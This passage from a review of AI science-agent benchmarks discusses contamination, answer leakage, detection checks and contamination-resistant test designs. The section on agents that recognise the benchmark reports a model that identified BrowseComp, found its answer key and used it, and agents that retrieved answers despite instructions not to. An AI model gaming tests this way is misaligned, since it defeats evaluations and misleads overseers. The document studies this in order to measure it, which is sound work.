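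For the drug-response task, the laboratory's choice of first experiment is well supported in general, because testing whether the pathway kills cells could save months of work on a side effect. But the best order also depends on how long each experiment takes. If that test took three weeks and the agents' first choice took two days, it could be sensible to run the quicker one first. Such rankings may depend more on a laboratory's particular circumstances than other answers do, which would help explain why no agent met a criterion about which experiment should come first.

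Recorded decisions are sometimes easier to recover. LABBench2 includes questions about why an expert panel excluded a study, with the panel's own reason as the correct answer, and the best model scored 90.0% on them. However, these questions are much more constrained than ranking experiments. The agent is told that the panel excluded the study, and the builders checked that an expert could answer each question from the research question and the study's design.

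Gamow Labs has biologists verify every task, but a reviewer who has seen the laboratory's decision may find it obvious in hindsight. A stronger check would be to give the same records to several biologists who don't know what happened. If seven out of ten made the laboratory's choice, an agent as good as those biologists would pass about 70% of the time, and a score of 100% would partly reflect its ability to predict this laboratory's habits. If only two out of ten agreed, the builder should probably accept several answers or drop the criterion.

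TwinLab-Bench largely avoids this problem by using what the laboratory later found as its answer key. For example, it is a fact that a pipette delivered 70% of a microlitre, whatever the scientists decided to do about it. However, such a key can only cover questions that the laboratory eventually settled, whereas much of the skill in choosing experiments lies in acting before anyone knows the answer.

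### Discarding the tasks that a model passes

Test builders often make tests harder by running a model on draft tasks and removing or changing those it passes. Gamow Labs reworks tasks that a solver passes trivially, and Terminal-Bench-Science rejected workflows that agents already solved easily. This avoids spending effort on uninformative tasks, but it can distort the ranking of the models.

Suppose a builder drafts 100 tasks and runs two models on them. Model A passes 60 and Model B passes 50, distributed like this:

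| | A passes | A fails |
|---|---|---|
| B passes | 40 | 10 |
| B fails | 20 | 30 |

The builder then discards every task that A passes. On the 40 that remain, B leads by 25% to 0%, although A is the better model. The filter removed all 20 tasks that only A passed and kept all ten that only B passed. If the builder reruns both models, A will pass a few tasks that it had failed through bad luck, which will narrow the gap but probably not close it.

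Removing only the 40 tasks that both models pass would avoid this. A would then pass 20 of the remaining 60 and B would pass 10, so A would keep its ten-task lead. But the builder would have to run every model in the comparison before finishing the test, and the tasks would not have been filtered against models released later.

Reworking a task introduces less bias than discarding it, but the new version still contains obstacles chosen because they stopped one model. If Gamow Labs' solver was Astra or a close relative, the tie between Astra and Opus 5.5 understates Astra's ability. Builders can reduce the bias by naming the model they used as a filter and leaving it out of the ranking, though other models from the same developer may share its weaknesses and still be at a disadvantage.

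## Contamination: how answers leak and how leakage is detected

An agent can also pass a task through contamination, for example by remembering the paper that described the failed assembly or by finding that paper during the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for overlap between a test and the training data, and treat an agent finding the answer key during the test as a separate problem. The two problems call for different checks, but both can inflate a score, so the broader sense is more useful to someone reading results.

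### How answers leak

| Route | What it would look like in the failed assembly |
|---|---|
| The test item was in the training data | The model trained on a public copy of the benchmark, including the answer key |
| The source was in the training data | The model trained on the paper that reported the empty colonies and the DpnI remedy |
| The agent finds the answer during the test | It searches for the plasmid's name and opens that paper |
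| File names or other metadata reveal the answer | The gel image has the name "no_DpnI.png" |

Writing new questions about old papers keeps the questions out of the training data but not the answers. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, also counts paraphrased questions and later discussions of a benchmark as training exposure. For example, a forum thread where someone complains that the DpnI question is unfair would leak the answer even to a model that was never trained on the benchmark or the paper.

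Leaks through metadata are easy to overlook because they can happen without anything being published. When Wan and Zhu asked Claude Fable 5.2 to name the sources of their TwinLab-Bench tasks, it could have read two of its correct answers from the task text. The order of the data can also reveal an answer. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of working out which variables cause which. The data listed causes before their effects, and exploiting this order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639.

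*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied leaks through web search on six sets of medical questions. It distinguishes search results that only point to a benchmark's files, pages that contain the question without its answer, and pages that contain both. On MedMCQA, a set drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent Tongyi DeepResearch came across the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its working answer was right 19% of the time at the step where the leaked answer appeared and 79% one step later, counting steps with no working answer as wrong.

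Pages that contained the question but not the answer did not reliably help. On MedMCQA, the agent scored 62% on questions where it opened such a page and 84% where it had only seen suspicious search results. Rereading a question is unlikely to have lowered its score, so the agent probably searched longer on questions it found hard and ran into more copies of them. The same bias weakens Wang and colleagues' estimate that leakage inflates scores by up to 4%, because they assume that questions with and without leaks are equally hard.

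Finding the answer online does not always change an agent's result. Gemini Deep Research opened a page containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions based on US medical licensing exams, yet it scored 99% with web search and 97% without. Shao and colleagues therefore check separately whether the agent could access the answer, whether it used the answer, and whether doing so raised its score.

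### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose a model was trained on the paper about the failed assembly but can't state its conclusion when asked. The definition counts this as contamination because its training data included material that gives away the answer. The effect on its score might be nil, but it might also be considerable, just as a person who read the paper years ago could forget the conclusion and still find DpnI more plausible for having read it.

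Models can partly remember test questions that they cannot reproduce exactly. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 513 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The model could partly reconstruct 76.6% of them but could reproduce none exactly. Some of the reconstruction may have been good guessing, but a test for exact recall alone would have shown no sign of memorization.

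A model that infers the answer from general biology is not contaminated. *DatalogBench* (2026), a test of writing queries in the database language Datalog, makes the same distinction for programs. Knowing the standard way to write a common query is ordinary competence, and a benchmark that penalised it would measure the wrong thing.

General knowledge can be enough for a model to predict a study's result. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) gave GPT-6 Sol the research questions of 2,131 biomedical papers that appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The model reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings. Among the papers that reported an effect, it correctly predicted the direction and statistical significance 83% of the time.

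GPT-6 Sol was right about only 16% of the papers that found no effect, and it predicted a significant effect for most of them. Much of its success must come from predicting an effect in the likely direction, which published papers usually report. Such guessing isn't contamination, but it could let an agent pass a test of data analysis without analysing any data.

The hardest case to judge is an agent that looks up the source paper, as a scientist would. Whether this is a leak depends on what the test is meant to measure. In LABBench2's search questions, finding the paper is part of the task. In the failed assembly example, the biologist could not have looked up the paper because nobody had solved the problem yet.

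A reasonable rule is that an agent may read only what a scientist in her position could have read at the time. That includes other people's accounts of empty colonies but excludes a later paper about her own plate. The rule is harder to justify if another laboratory published the same diagnosis a year after her experiment, because a biologist with that problem today would want to find that paper, and so would anyone using an agent.

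### Allowing, blocking or filtering web access

The case for allowing web access is that scientists search constantly, so a test without it measures an agent few people would use. Removing search is meant to limit contamination, but it also favours models that have memorised more.

Open access can invalidate a test, though. Shao and colleagues audited 494 passing runs by GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 on Frontier Science, an OpenAI benchmark of scientific research problems. They flagged 67.0% of the runs, mostly because the agent had found the source paper and copied its solution. Runs that closely matched the source scored 0.850 on average, compared with 0.403 for runs without a close match.

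The auditor was a language model that read the logs. On 53 runs that people had labelled, it caught 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged two of 12 genuine solutions, so the real share of copied answers may well be higher than it reported. In the other three runs, the agent answered from memory without using any tools, which an audit of searches can't catch.

Blocking web access completely prevents agents from finding the answers online, and it is simple to check. However, answers can still leak through a model's training data, and blocking the web also removes material that agents need to solve tasks legitimately. In Li and colleagues' tasks, for example, agents have to look up how a health survey defined its variables, so the researchers kept search but limited it to records from before the paper under test.

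Some databases fill in a missing day and month in a publication date as 1 January, which can make a paper look months older than it is. Li and colleagues recheck every date and remove links to papers that cite an earlier one. None of the 8,071 records their tools returned had a date after the cutoff. This is good evidence that the filter worked as designed, although an older page with a later correction could still pass it.

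Other filters block specific sources. Wan and Zhu let agents search the web but block the laboratory's record and the names of the benchmark and its tasks. They also scan everything that reaches the agent for forbidden text and invalidate the run if they find any. A blocklist protects only against the copies its builder knows about.

Restricting agents to reputable sources isn't enough to prevent leakage. Valyu, a research agent that seems to search curated collections such as PubMed, didn't come across the answers to any of the 100 medical licensing questions. But Wang and colleagues found a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts.

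For tests of experimental judgement, filtering by both date and source seems the best default, because it comes closest to limiting the agent to what the scientist could have known. It also makes the test somewhat less realistic, since the filter blocks some useful pages. Running some tasks both with and without the filter would show how much it changes the scores.

### Closed-book probes

Leaks through training data are harder to detect because developers rarely publish that data. Even when the data is available, a search for matching text misses paraphrased questions. Another method checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order than in shuffled orders, which would suggest that it trained on the benchmark file. *Excess Separability* points out that this method can't detect questions that reached the model one at a time.

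The usual alternative is a closed-book probe, in which the model is asked for a task's source or answer without tools or data. Wan and Zhu ran two separate sessions for each of their 52 tasks, asking for the source and what the model remembered of it in one, and for the most likely answer in the other. Another model call graded both replies against the answer key.

| Model | Sources named | Source conclusions recalled |
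|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 16 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-flash | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 1 | 0 |

Opus 5.5 also derived the full answer without data for two tasks, presumably by reasoning from general knowledge. So there is little sign that these models could recite the answers. Probes of this kind can detect substantial recall when it exists. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of the questions in BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, without searching. Several smaller models averaged 1.5%.

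Neither a correct nor a wrong answer to a probe establishes whether GPT-5.5 has seen the test. If it answers correctly, it may have learned many of the facts being probed from ordinary web pages. If it answers wrongly, it might still recall more once it sees the laboratory's files, or remember enough to favour one explanation without being able to name it.

A model's reports about its own memory are also a poor guide to contamination. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Sol reported being unsure whether it knew the findings of 317 papers, and it correctly predicted 95% of the reported effects among them. All the papers came out after the model's training cutoff, so their apparent familiarity probably came from the topic.

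One way to look for the influence of partial memory is to compare scores on tasks whose source the model can and can't name. On TwinLab-Bench, Opus 5.5 averaged 43.3 on the nine tasks whose source it named and 43.2 on the 22 it did not recognise. The close match is mostly luck, so it isn't strong evidence that recognition didn't help. Task scores tend to be either zero or high, so an average of 43.3 over nine tasks probably means four passes, and one more pass would have raised it to about 54.

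If a pass is worth about 95 points, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is roughly

$$47\sqrt{\frac{1}{9}+\frac{1}{22}} \approx 19 \text{ points}$$

where 47 is the approximate standard deviation of a single task's score. The data are therefore compatible with a benefit, or a penalty, of more than 30 points. The tasks also differ in other ways. A model may be more likely to recognise a famous dispute, which could also be harder to settle.

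Fable 5.2's scores have the same problem. It averaged 49.0 on the 16 tasks whose source it named, 32.2 on the 21 whose source it partly named, and 58.7 on the 15 whose source it did not name. Knowing the source surely doesn't make a task harder, so chance and differences between the tasks must explain much of this pattern, and they could just as easily hide a real benefit from memory.

### Removing the data

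Builders can also run a task without the evidence needed to solve it. If an agent still passes, the answer must have come from elsewhere. Li and colleagues ran this test on 25 analysis tasks from studies published between July and September 2026, after the stated cutoffs of the eight models they tested.

| Model | Pass rate without data or tools | Pass rate with both |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.7% | 94.7% |
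| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.7% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 94.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.0% | 74.7% |

These studies are unlikely to have been in the training data, so prediction probably explains most of the results in the first column. If the studies had been five years old, a reader could easily have taken the same results as proof of contamination. Removing a study's data therefore shows how much of a score doesn't depend on that data, but not whether that part comes from memory or an educated guess.

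Wan and Zhu ran the same kind of check when they gave Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-flash no budget for experiments. They ran each model once on each of the 33 TwinLab-Bench tasks whose decisive data are missing from the files that agents receive at the start, and neither model passed any of them. With the normal budget, Opus 5.5 had passed about half of the 33 tasks and DeepSeek-flash had passed six, so the result for Opus is more informative.

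To see what 33 failures can exclude, suppose that Opus 5.5 had the same chance $p$ of passing each task without experiments. The largest $p$ that would still produce 33 failures in a row at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^{33} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.087$$

So a true pass rate of 5% would be quite compatible with the result, but a rate of 20% would not.

The scoring partly explains this result, because some of the credit is for evidence from the agent's own experiments. Even an agent that remembered every conclusion could fail. The check shows that memory alone doesn't earn a pass, which is what a user of the benchmark mainly needs to know, though the model may still remember some of the conclusions.

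It also cannot detect memory that helps an agent choose experiments. In the oyster task, an agent with a vague memory that the smallest pipette transfer was at fault would fail with no budget. With a budget, it might test that transfer first and pass easily. A better way to look for this would be to compare how quickly agents reach the decisive experiment on tasks they recognise and on tasks they don't.

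### Changing the hidden truth

A more direct check is to change the correct answer and see whether the agent notices. In the failed assembly, a test builder could keep the gel, the notes and the crowded control plate but change the cause to linear plasmid copies that closed up on themselves without the gene. Treatment with DpnI would then leave the number of colonies unchanged. An agent that recited the published diagnosis would still blame leftover template, while one that relied on its experimental results would reject that explanation.

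Wan and Zhu made 11 such changes. They took each new cause from a documented case of the same kind of problem and kept the task description and starting files the same, word for word. Before running an agent, they confirmed that a known solution could still pass. In eight cases, the agent's conclusion followed the new state of the laboratory. In a ninth, it followed the new state only in direction, and in a tenth, it was consistent with the new state but unverified. They excluded the remaining case because the agent never ran an experiment on the part that had changed. The agent did not mention the source study in any run.

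Following the new state in eight out of ten tasks is enough to rule out an agent that mostly recites. An agent that recited the published answer on two-thirds of such tasks would follow the new state eight or more times out of ten only about 0.3% of the time. Occasional recitation is harder to rule out. Even if none of the ten conclusions came from memory, the true recitation rate could be as high as 26%, by the same calculation as for the 33 failures.

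The test is also limited because Opus 5.5 had little or no memory to overcome, since the closed-book probe had found that it remembered none of the conclusions. To learn whether an agent trusts its readings over a remembered answer, a builder would have to alter tasks whose answers the model can recite. Partial memory could also help on the original tasks without affecting results on the altered ones, because an agent might test the remembered cause first, see that it was wrong, and change its mind.

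### Comparing tasks from before and after the cutoff

If a model does better on tasks from before its knowledge cutoff than on similar tasks from after it, the cause may be contamination, or the newer tasks may be harder. A second model whose cutoff comes before both sets can help separate these explanations, because it should not have seen the answers to either.

Suppose model A, whose cutoff falls between the two sets, passes 70% of the old tasks and 55% of the new ones. Model B, with the earlier cutoff, passes 50% and 45%. These numbers are invented. A rough estimate of the effect of exposure on A is

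$$(70-55)-(50-45)=10 \text{ percentage points}$$

With 25 tasks in each set, the standard error would be about 20 points, or somewhat less if the two models tend to fail the same tasks. A laboratory benchmark of ordinary size could therefore miss a substantial effect.

The dates can also be misleading. Developers report the cutoffs themselves, and later stages of training may use newer material. A paper's findings may also have appeared earlier in a preprint, which is why Li and colleagues excluded 95 candidate papers. For TwinLab-Bench, Wan and Zhu released data on when each source appeared relative to Opus 5.5's cutoff. Others can use these data to try the comparison, but with 52 very different tasks the result would be imprecise.

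Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date is no substitute for new tasks. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which models kept using later knowledge despite such instructions.

### Agents that recognise the benchmark

An agent may also work out which test it is taking and look for the answers. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had done this on BrowseComp. As Vishwarupe and colleagues describe it, the model noticed that a question was extremely specific and combined many conditions, as benchmark questions often do. It guessed that the question came from BrowseComp, found the answer key and used it.

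Such incidents had little effect on the published scores. Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions when several copies of Opus 4.6 worked together on BrowseComp. When it removed the leaks and ran those questions again, eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reported five correct answers out of 11 and a fall from 82.62% to 82.07%.

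Pang and colleagues found larger effects in some other models. They flagged runs in which an agent tried to reach benchmark material and the page it received closely matched the question, then blocked those pages and measured accuracy again. The fall in the overall score is the share of affected runs multiplied by the fall in accuracy on them. For an agent called Agents-A1, this was

$$0.112 \times (91.6-46.5) \approx 5.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

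Across the five models, 2.1% to 11.2% of runs were affected, and correcting for this lowered overall scores by 0.1 to 5.1 points. Agents-A1 dropped from 63.4% to 58.3%, which moved it below Pang and colleagues' own model, at 61.6%. They have an interest in that result, but their correction is easy to follow.

Laboratory benchmarks with open web access probably face the same risk. A question that must identify a single figure in a single paper has much the same unusual specificity that made BrowseComp recognizable as a test. Telling agents not to look for the answer may not stop them. Li and colleagues cite SciConBench, a test based on systematic reviews, in which agents retrieved the published conclusion despite being told not to.

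Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Vishwarupe and colleagues report work by Anthropic that examined a model's internal activity and found signs of recognition on about 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in fewer than 1% of real conversations. A log in which the agent never mentions the benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it didn't recognise the test, although recognising a test doesn't by itself give the agent the answers.

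## Building tests that resist contamination, and what each method costs

Leaks are hard to detect afterwards, so many test builders start from material that should not give a model the answer. They use studies newer than the training data, simulate data, alter well-known facts, or make agents take raw readings instead of giving them published results. All of these methods still allow some leaks, and most make the task less like ordinary laboratory work.

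### Studies newer than the model

Li and colleagues built BioStudyBench from studies published after the models' knowledge cutoffs, to keep the answers out of the training data. They began with 404,019 records that first appeared in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, between July and September 2026. Automatic filters and a language model reduced these to 2,131 studies of existing data, each with a single claim that a program could check.

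GPT-6 Sol had correctly guessed many of these results from the questions alone, so Li and colleagues gave those studies lower priority. A further review left 35 studies, and 25 of these passed the remaining checks and became tasks. Three months of biomedical publishing yielded about one task for every 16,000 records. The best model still passed about half of the tasks when given no data, so the screening only partly prevented guessing.

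In each task, the agent gets a neutral question and the name of a public data source, but no files. It must download the data, work out what the variables mean and run the analysis within 90 minutes. It passes if its main estimate falls inside the paper's 95% confidence interval. If the paper reports only an association, the agent must match the direction and statistical significance of that association.

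Data and tools raised the pass rate by 47 percentage points on average. The tasks separated the weaker models well, with Qwen3.8 27B at 56.0% and GLM 5.3 at 81.3%. But the three best models all scored between 93% and 95%. The test was therefore close to saturation when it came out, which shows that new studies aren't necessarily hard to reproduce.

The tasks are realistic work for an epidemiologist, such as estimating how common urinary incontinence is in the United States or searching a public database for side effects of a menopause drug. But the filters kept only studies that reanalysed existing data, so no task involves planning or troubleshooting a laboratory experiment.

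The answer key is the result the paper reported, but another analysis may be just as defensible. One paper found that administration took up 17.9% of costs at the median non-profit hospital. GLM 5.3's main answer was 20.42%, based on costs before an accounting adjustment. Its secondary result, based on adjusted costs, was 17.40%, which is close to the paper's figure. Li and colleagues list unstated choices of this kind among the causes of failure.

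### Why recent tasks expire

BioStudyBench protects against contamination only until models with later training cutoffs arrive. Developers reported cutoffs for the eight models ranging from September 2025 (Qwen3.8 27B) to June 2026 (Claude Opus 5.5). A successor to Opus with an October cutoff could have trained on all 25 papers, while a new Qwen model might have seen none of them. Comparing the two would then favour the model with newer training data.

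Li and colleagues can run their pipeline again on newer papers, but the new tasks may be easier or harder, so a builder would have to run the same older model on both sets to compare their difficulty. The scores are also imprecise because each set has only 25 tasks. Including earlier papers would provide more tasks, but fewer models would have training cutoffs that predate all the papers.

Preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal publishes them, can also put a result into the training data months before its official date. Li and colleagues therefore date each study by its earliest appearance on a preprint server, on a journal's website or in print. This catches most cases, but it could miss a preprint with a different title or a result that first appeared in a thesis or conference abstract.

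A new paper can also use old data. One task uses American health surveys from 1999 to 2016 to estimate how common hepatitis C is among men who have sex with men, and someone could have calculated a similar figure years ago. Li and colleagues told the model that reviewed candidate papers to treat numbers from a data provider's own earlier reports as easy to recall. This is a sensible precaution, but the model can't find every earlier analysis of a popular survey.

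### Simulated data with a known answer

A simulated dataset has no source paper, because it doesn't exist until the builder's program generates it. At OpenAI, Li and Ho (2026), in *GeneBench*, introduced 103 simulated problems in genomics and related fields in April. The June version, *GeneBench-Pro*, has 129. Its builders dropped three of the original problems, substantially redesigned 54, kept the other 46 and added 29. To plant a known answer, they work roughly as follows:

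1. They choose a quantity to estimate and a kind of analysis that scientists actually do, avoiding well-known textbook examples.
2. They write a program that generates the data, including faults such as a biased sample or a bad batch of measurements.
3. They run the correct analysis on the generated files and use its result as the answer key.
4. They run plausible but wrong analyses and check that the results fall clearly outside the range the grader accepts.
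5. They have models attempt the problem and read the logs for shortcuts and ambiguities.

The answer key is the result of the correct analysis, which may differ from the number set in the program. Suppose the program gives each of 1,000 simulated people a 5% chance of carrying a gene variant, and 62 of them happen to carry it. A careful analyst would report 6.2%, so a grader that accepts only a narrow range around 5% could mark correct work wrong.

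One problem concerns DRX1, a gene in an invented screening programme. A child can have the disease only if both parents carry a faulty copy. The agent has to estimate the risk to a couple when one partner has tested negative and the other comes from a list of potential partners. It gets five tables, including raw test signals and controls. It must discard signals from similar DNA elsewhere in the genome and work out how often the test misses carriers. It must also average over everyone on the list of partners, including those who never took the test. The last step is simple:

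$$\text{risk} = P(\text{carrier} \mid \text{negative test}) \times P(\text{partner is a carrier}) \times \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The correct values are 0.0396 for the first factor and 0.00277 for the risk. A mistake at any earlier stage changes the final number, and the grader gives no partial credit. The problems contain 3 to 13 such decisions, with a median of 6.

*GeneBench-Pro* gives a good reason for not using real data. Real datasets often allow several reasonable choices, and a test builder may not think of them all. Suppose that at each of six decisions, an expert has a 10% chance of making a defensible choice that leads to an answer the key doesn't accept. An expert who makes no real mistakes would then pass only $0.9^6$, or 53%, of the time. With simulated data, the builder can include evidence that rules out all but one choice. OpenAI adds that a program can then grade the answer, which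 avoids the variability of grading with a rubric.

### Scores and expert review

In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of its attempts, and a more expensive version, Sol Pro, passed 31.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 was the best model from another developer, at 16.0%. Newer models probably do better, but the test was far from saturated. Sol's score rose from 3.7% at the lowest reasoning setting to 28.7% at the highest. This suggests it was working the answers out, because recalling a memorised number shouldn't need so much reasoning.

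Sol failed every attempt at 45.7% of the problems. A group that large could include faulty problems as well as hard ones, so it matters that eleven outside experts, from graduate students to professors, reviewed 84 candidate problems. The builders kept 82 of them.

The reviewers found serious mistakes. In one problem, the reference solution implemented the task's statistical method incorrectly. In another, a faulty formula in the simulator made the genetic similarity between parents and children too low. In a third, the grading penalized a reasonable way of handling uncertainty, so the builders changed it to accept that approach. Simulating the data therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer key, because the simulator and the reference solution can both contain errors.

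The other 47 problems had no outside review. Sol passed 34.1% of attempts on them and 25.7% on the reviewed problems, whereas models should do worse on the unreviewed problems if many of them were impossible. This is only weak reassurance, because the builders did not choose the reviewed problems at random and had also asked the reviewers for ways to make the problems harder.

The reviewers saw the intended solution, so they faced the same risk of hindsight bias as Gamow Labs' reviewers. *GeneBench-Pro* estimates that a typical problem would take an expert 10 to 40 hours, at $100 to $200 an hour. Having one expert attempt each of the 129 problems without seeing the solution would therefore cost between about $130,000 and $1 million.

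GPT-5.5 scored 25.0% on the original benchmark and 12.0% on the new one. Correcting faulty problems usually raises scores, as it did when Phylo repaired BixBench, so the added difficulty probably lowered the score more than the repairs raised it.

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

*GeneBench-Pro* takes its analysis patterns from the literature and experts, and its reviewers were asked to look for contrived set-ups. The individual faults are probably realistic, because laboratories do have bad batches and screening programmes test only some of the people on their lists.

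The combination is less realistic. In a designed problem, most oddities are there for a reason, and the data always contain enough evidence to settle the answer. A real dataset has many oddities that don't matter, and sometimes the right conclusion is that the question can't be answered. An agent that treats every anomaly as a clue would therefore do better on the simulated problems than in a laboratory. *GeneBench-Pro* acknowledges that it doesn't try to reproduce the missing documentation, scale or peculiarities of real studies.

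Effect sizes may also differ from real ones. The answers to the DRX1 problem imply that about 28% of the potential partners are carriers. Sickle-cell trait is that common in parts of Africa, but only about 4% of people of northern European descent carry a cystic fibrosis variant. A high frequency may help separate right answers from wrong ones, but it also makes the problem less typical.

The prompts tell agents that the data came from a real experiment. This may stop some agents from treating the task as a puzzle, but it won't help with an agent that can tell the data are simulated. It would be better to mix simulated files with real ones and ask experts to tell them apart. If experts could do this easily, a model probably could too. Builders could also count how often each fault occurs in real datasets and plant it about as often in the simulated ones, which is close to what Brunswik recommended.

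Because the data are simulated, agents can't recall the answers from a source paper, and the agents in this benchmark had no internet access, so they couldn't search for answers either. A developer could still train a model on similar problems until it learned the usual traps. If a problem leaked, the builders could generate new data from the same program so that a model couldn't reuse a memorised number, though it could still apply a memorised method.

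### Altered laws of nature

Even when a test uses new data, a model may already know the answer. Given a newly simulated planet, for example, it may name Newton's law of gravity without analysing the orbit. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) addresses this by pairing simulated worlds that obey familiar laws with near copies that don't. In one copy, gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2.

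The agent, a version of Claude Code, receives a table of observations with neutral variable names and has to report an equation. Chauhan marks the equation by using it to predict later observations and a run with a different starting point, and by comparing it with the law that generated the data.

| System | Familiar exponent | Altered exponent | Predicted well | Found the altered law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
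| Gravity (force against distance) | 2 | 2.3 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Drag (resistance against speed) | 1 | 1.6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Spring (force against stretch) | 1 | 1.3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

In one drag run, the agent's fit gave an exponent of about 1.54, but the agent reported the familiar value of 1 because it was simpler. Its predictions were still accurate enough to pass. In the gravity runs, the agent usually found the right exponent, but small errors may have built up over several orbits and made the predictions inaccurate. A test that checked only predictions would have passed the wrong drag law and failed most of the correct gravity laws.

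These runs don't show that prior knowledge misled the agent. Chauhan had graded 22 of 60 planned trials, and only two of those were in worlds with familiar laws. The altered laws may be harder to find, or the data may not distinguish them from the familiar ones. Inventing a world can also create accidental regularities. In another family of tasks, agents kept finding a conserved quantity that Chauhan had not intended.

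### Whether altered facts punish good habits

A scientist shouldn't give up a well-supported law because of one odd dataset. Bayes' rule shows how much evidence she would need. Suppose she considers the familiar law 1,000 times as likely as the altered one, and the data are 50 times as likely under the altered law. Her odds for the altered law should then be

$$\frac{1}{1000} \times 50 = \frac{1}{20}$$

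She should still prefer the familiar law by 20 to 1. The test would mark her wrong, even though she reasoned correctly from what she knew.

Astronomy has examples of both outcomes. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit in the nineteenth century, astronomers kept Newton's law, looked for an unseen planet and found Neptune. They also tried to explain Mercury's orbit with an unseen planet, but that planet did not exist, and Newton's law had to be replaced.

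An altered-law test can penalize agents for sensibly relying on prior knowledge when the evidence for the altered law is weak. Chauhan, who describes prior knowledge as useful, planned two safeguards. The first checks whether a statistical fit to the data the agent received can distinguish the altered law from the real one. The second gives agents increasingly strong evidence for the same altered law and measures when they change their answer. Neither was complete, so it isn't clear whether failures such as those on the spring were unreasonable.

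Including worlds where the familiar laws hold also makes the test fairer. Without them, an agent could do well by assuming that every law has been altered, which would be a bad habit in a laboratory. A test builder could also give credit to an agent that reports an exponent of about 1.5 and adds that the familiar law fits nearly as well.

Altering a scientific law makes recall counterproductive, which recent studies and simulated data don't do on their own. But the task then no longer resembles normal science. For laboratory work, it usually seems better to change which ordinary cause is present, as Wan and Zhu did in TwinLab-Bench, because a good scientist would have no strong reason to resist the new answer.

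### Raw measurements behind virtual instruments

A test builder can leave the physical facts unchanged and withhold the published presentation of the results. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this with 37 tasks in condensed-matter physics, the study of materials such as magnets and superconductors. The agent uses laboratory control software to set a voltage or a magnetic field, and it gets back a reading from a virtual instrument rather than a figure or a data file. In nearly all the tasks, this reading was recorded in the original experiment or interpolated between recorded values.

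This hides the conclusions that a paper's figures and captions would reveal, but a model may still have memorized them in training. Cai and colleagues looked for data that were unlikely to be in training sets, yet 20 of the 37 tasks use publicly released datasets. One of these tasks asks for a Curie temperature, the temperature above which a material loses its permanent magnetism, and a model might reproduce the value from a paper in its training data. The grading prioritizes sound procedure over a particular final number, so a memorized answer alone would probably get little credit. Comparing scores on the 20 public-data tasks with scores on the other 17 would be a rough but useful check for contamination.

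Cai and colleagues also plan to release the prompts, rubrics, reference answers and raw data. Other researchers will then be able to check the tasks, but later models could be trained on them.

Ten combinations of models and agent software averaged 1.89 out of 4. They met 70–83% of the criteria for taking measurements but only 28–46% of those for analysing them. The strongest models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-codex, are now well behind the leading models, so the gap between measurement and analysis is more informative than the scores.

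When Cai and colleagues gave nine of the ten combinations clean data files instead of instruments, all nine did better at analysis. Opus 4.6 went from meeting 46% of the analysis criteria to meeting 79%. A benchmark that supplied files would have made Opus 4.6 look much better at this kind of physics. The clean files removed both bad measurements and the distraction of a long session, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

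The virtual instruments are realistic in how the agent operates them, but less so in how they behave. Their readings don't drift over time or depend on what the instrument did before (hysteresis). The agent also faces no penalty for taking measurements, so it has little reason to choose a quick, informative one over a slow sweep. Cai and colleagues recognise these gaps. The gaps would matter most when testing an agent that is good at physics but careless with equipment.

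Experts supervised every stage of building the 37 tasks. To produce tasks faster, Cai and colleagues had language models write another 47 from published papers and datasets, and an expert reviewed the results. These semi-synthetic tasks were much easier. The average score across nine combinations was 3.07, compared with 1.88 on the original 37 tasks.

Cai and colleagues think the automatically written tasks ask narrower questions and need fewer judgments in sequence. That is probably the main reason for the higher scores, but contamination may have contributed, because all 47 tasks come from published papers. A builder could test this by having experts write new questions about the same papers. If scores fell to the level of the original 37 tasks, the narrower questions would explain the difference.

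### The methods compared

Test builders can also use unpublished laboratory records. Agents then can't get the answers from a source paper, and the tasks keep the clutter of real work without builders having to invent anything. But the protection lasts only until the laboratory publishes, and the supply depends on laboratories' willingness to share their notes.

| Method | Contamination | Ecological validity | Difficulty |
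|---|---|---|---|
| Recent studies | Low until cutoffs catch up, apart from preprints and older analyses of the same data | Real questions and data, but only results that somebody published and a program can score | Hard to control; the best models passed about 94% |
| Simulated data | No source to recall, but models can learn the usual traps | Realistic steps, but tidier faults than in real data | Easy to adjust; the best model passed 31.5% |
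| Altered facts | Recall gives the wrong answer, but agents may learn to expect a twist | Low | Depends on how strongly the data contradict the familiar answer |
| Virtual instruments | The files don't reveal the conclusion, but a model may remember it | Real readings and control software, without drift or delays | High when experts wrote the tasks, much lower when models did |
| Unpublished records | No public source until the laboratory publishes | High for the laboratory that kept the records | Depends on the problems the laboratory happened to have |

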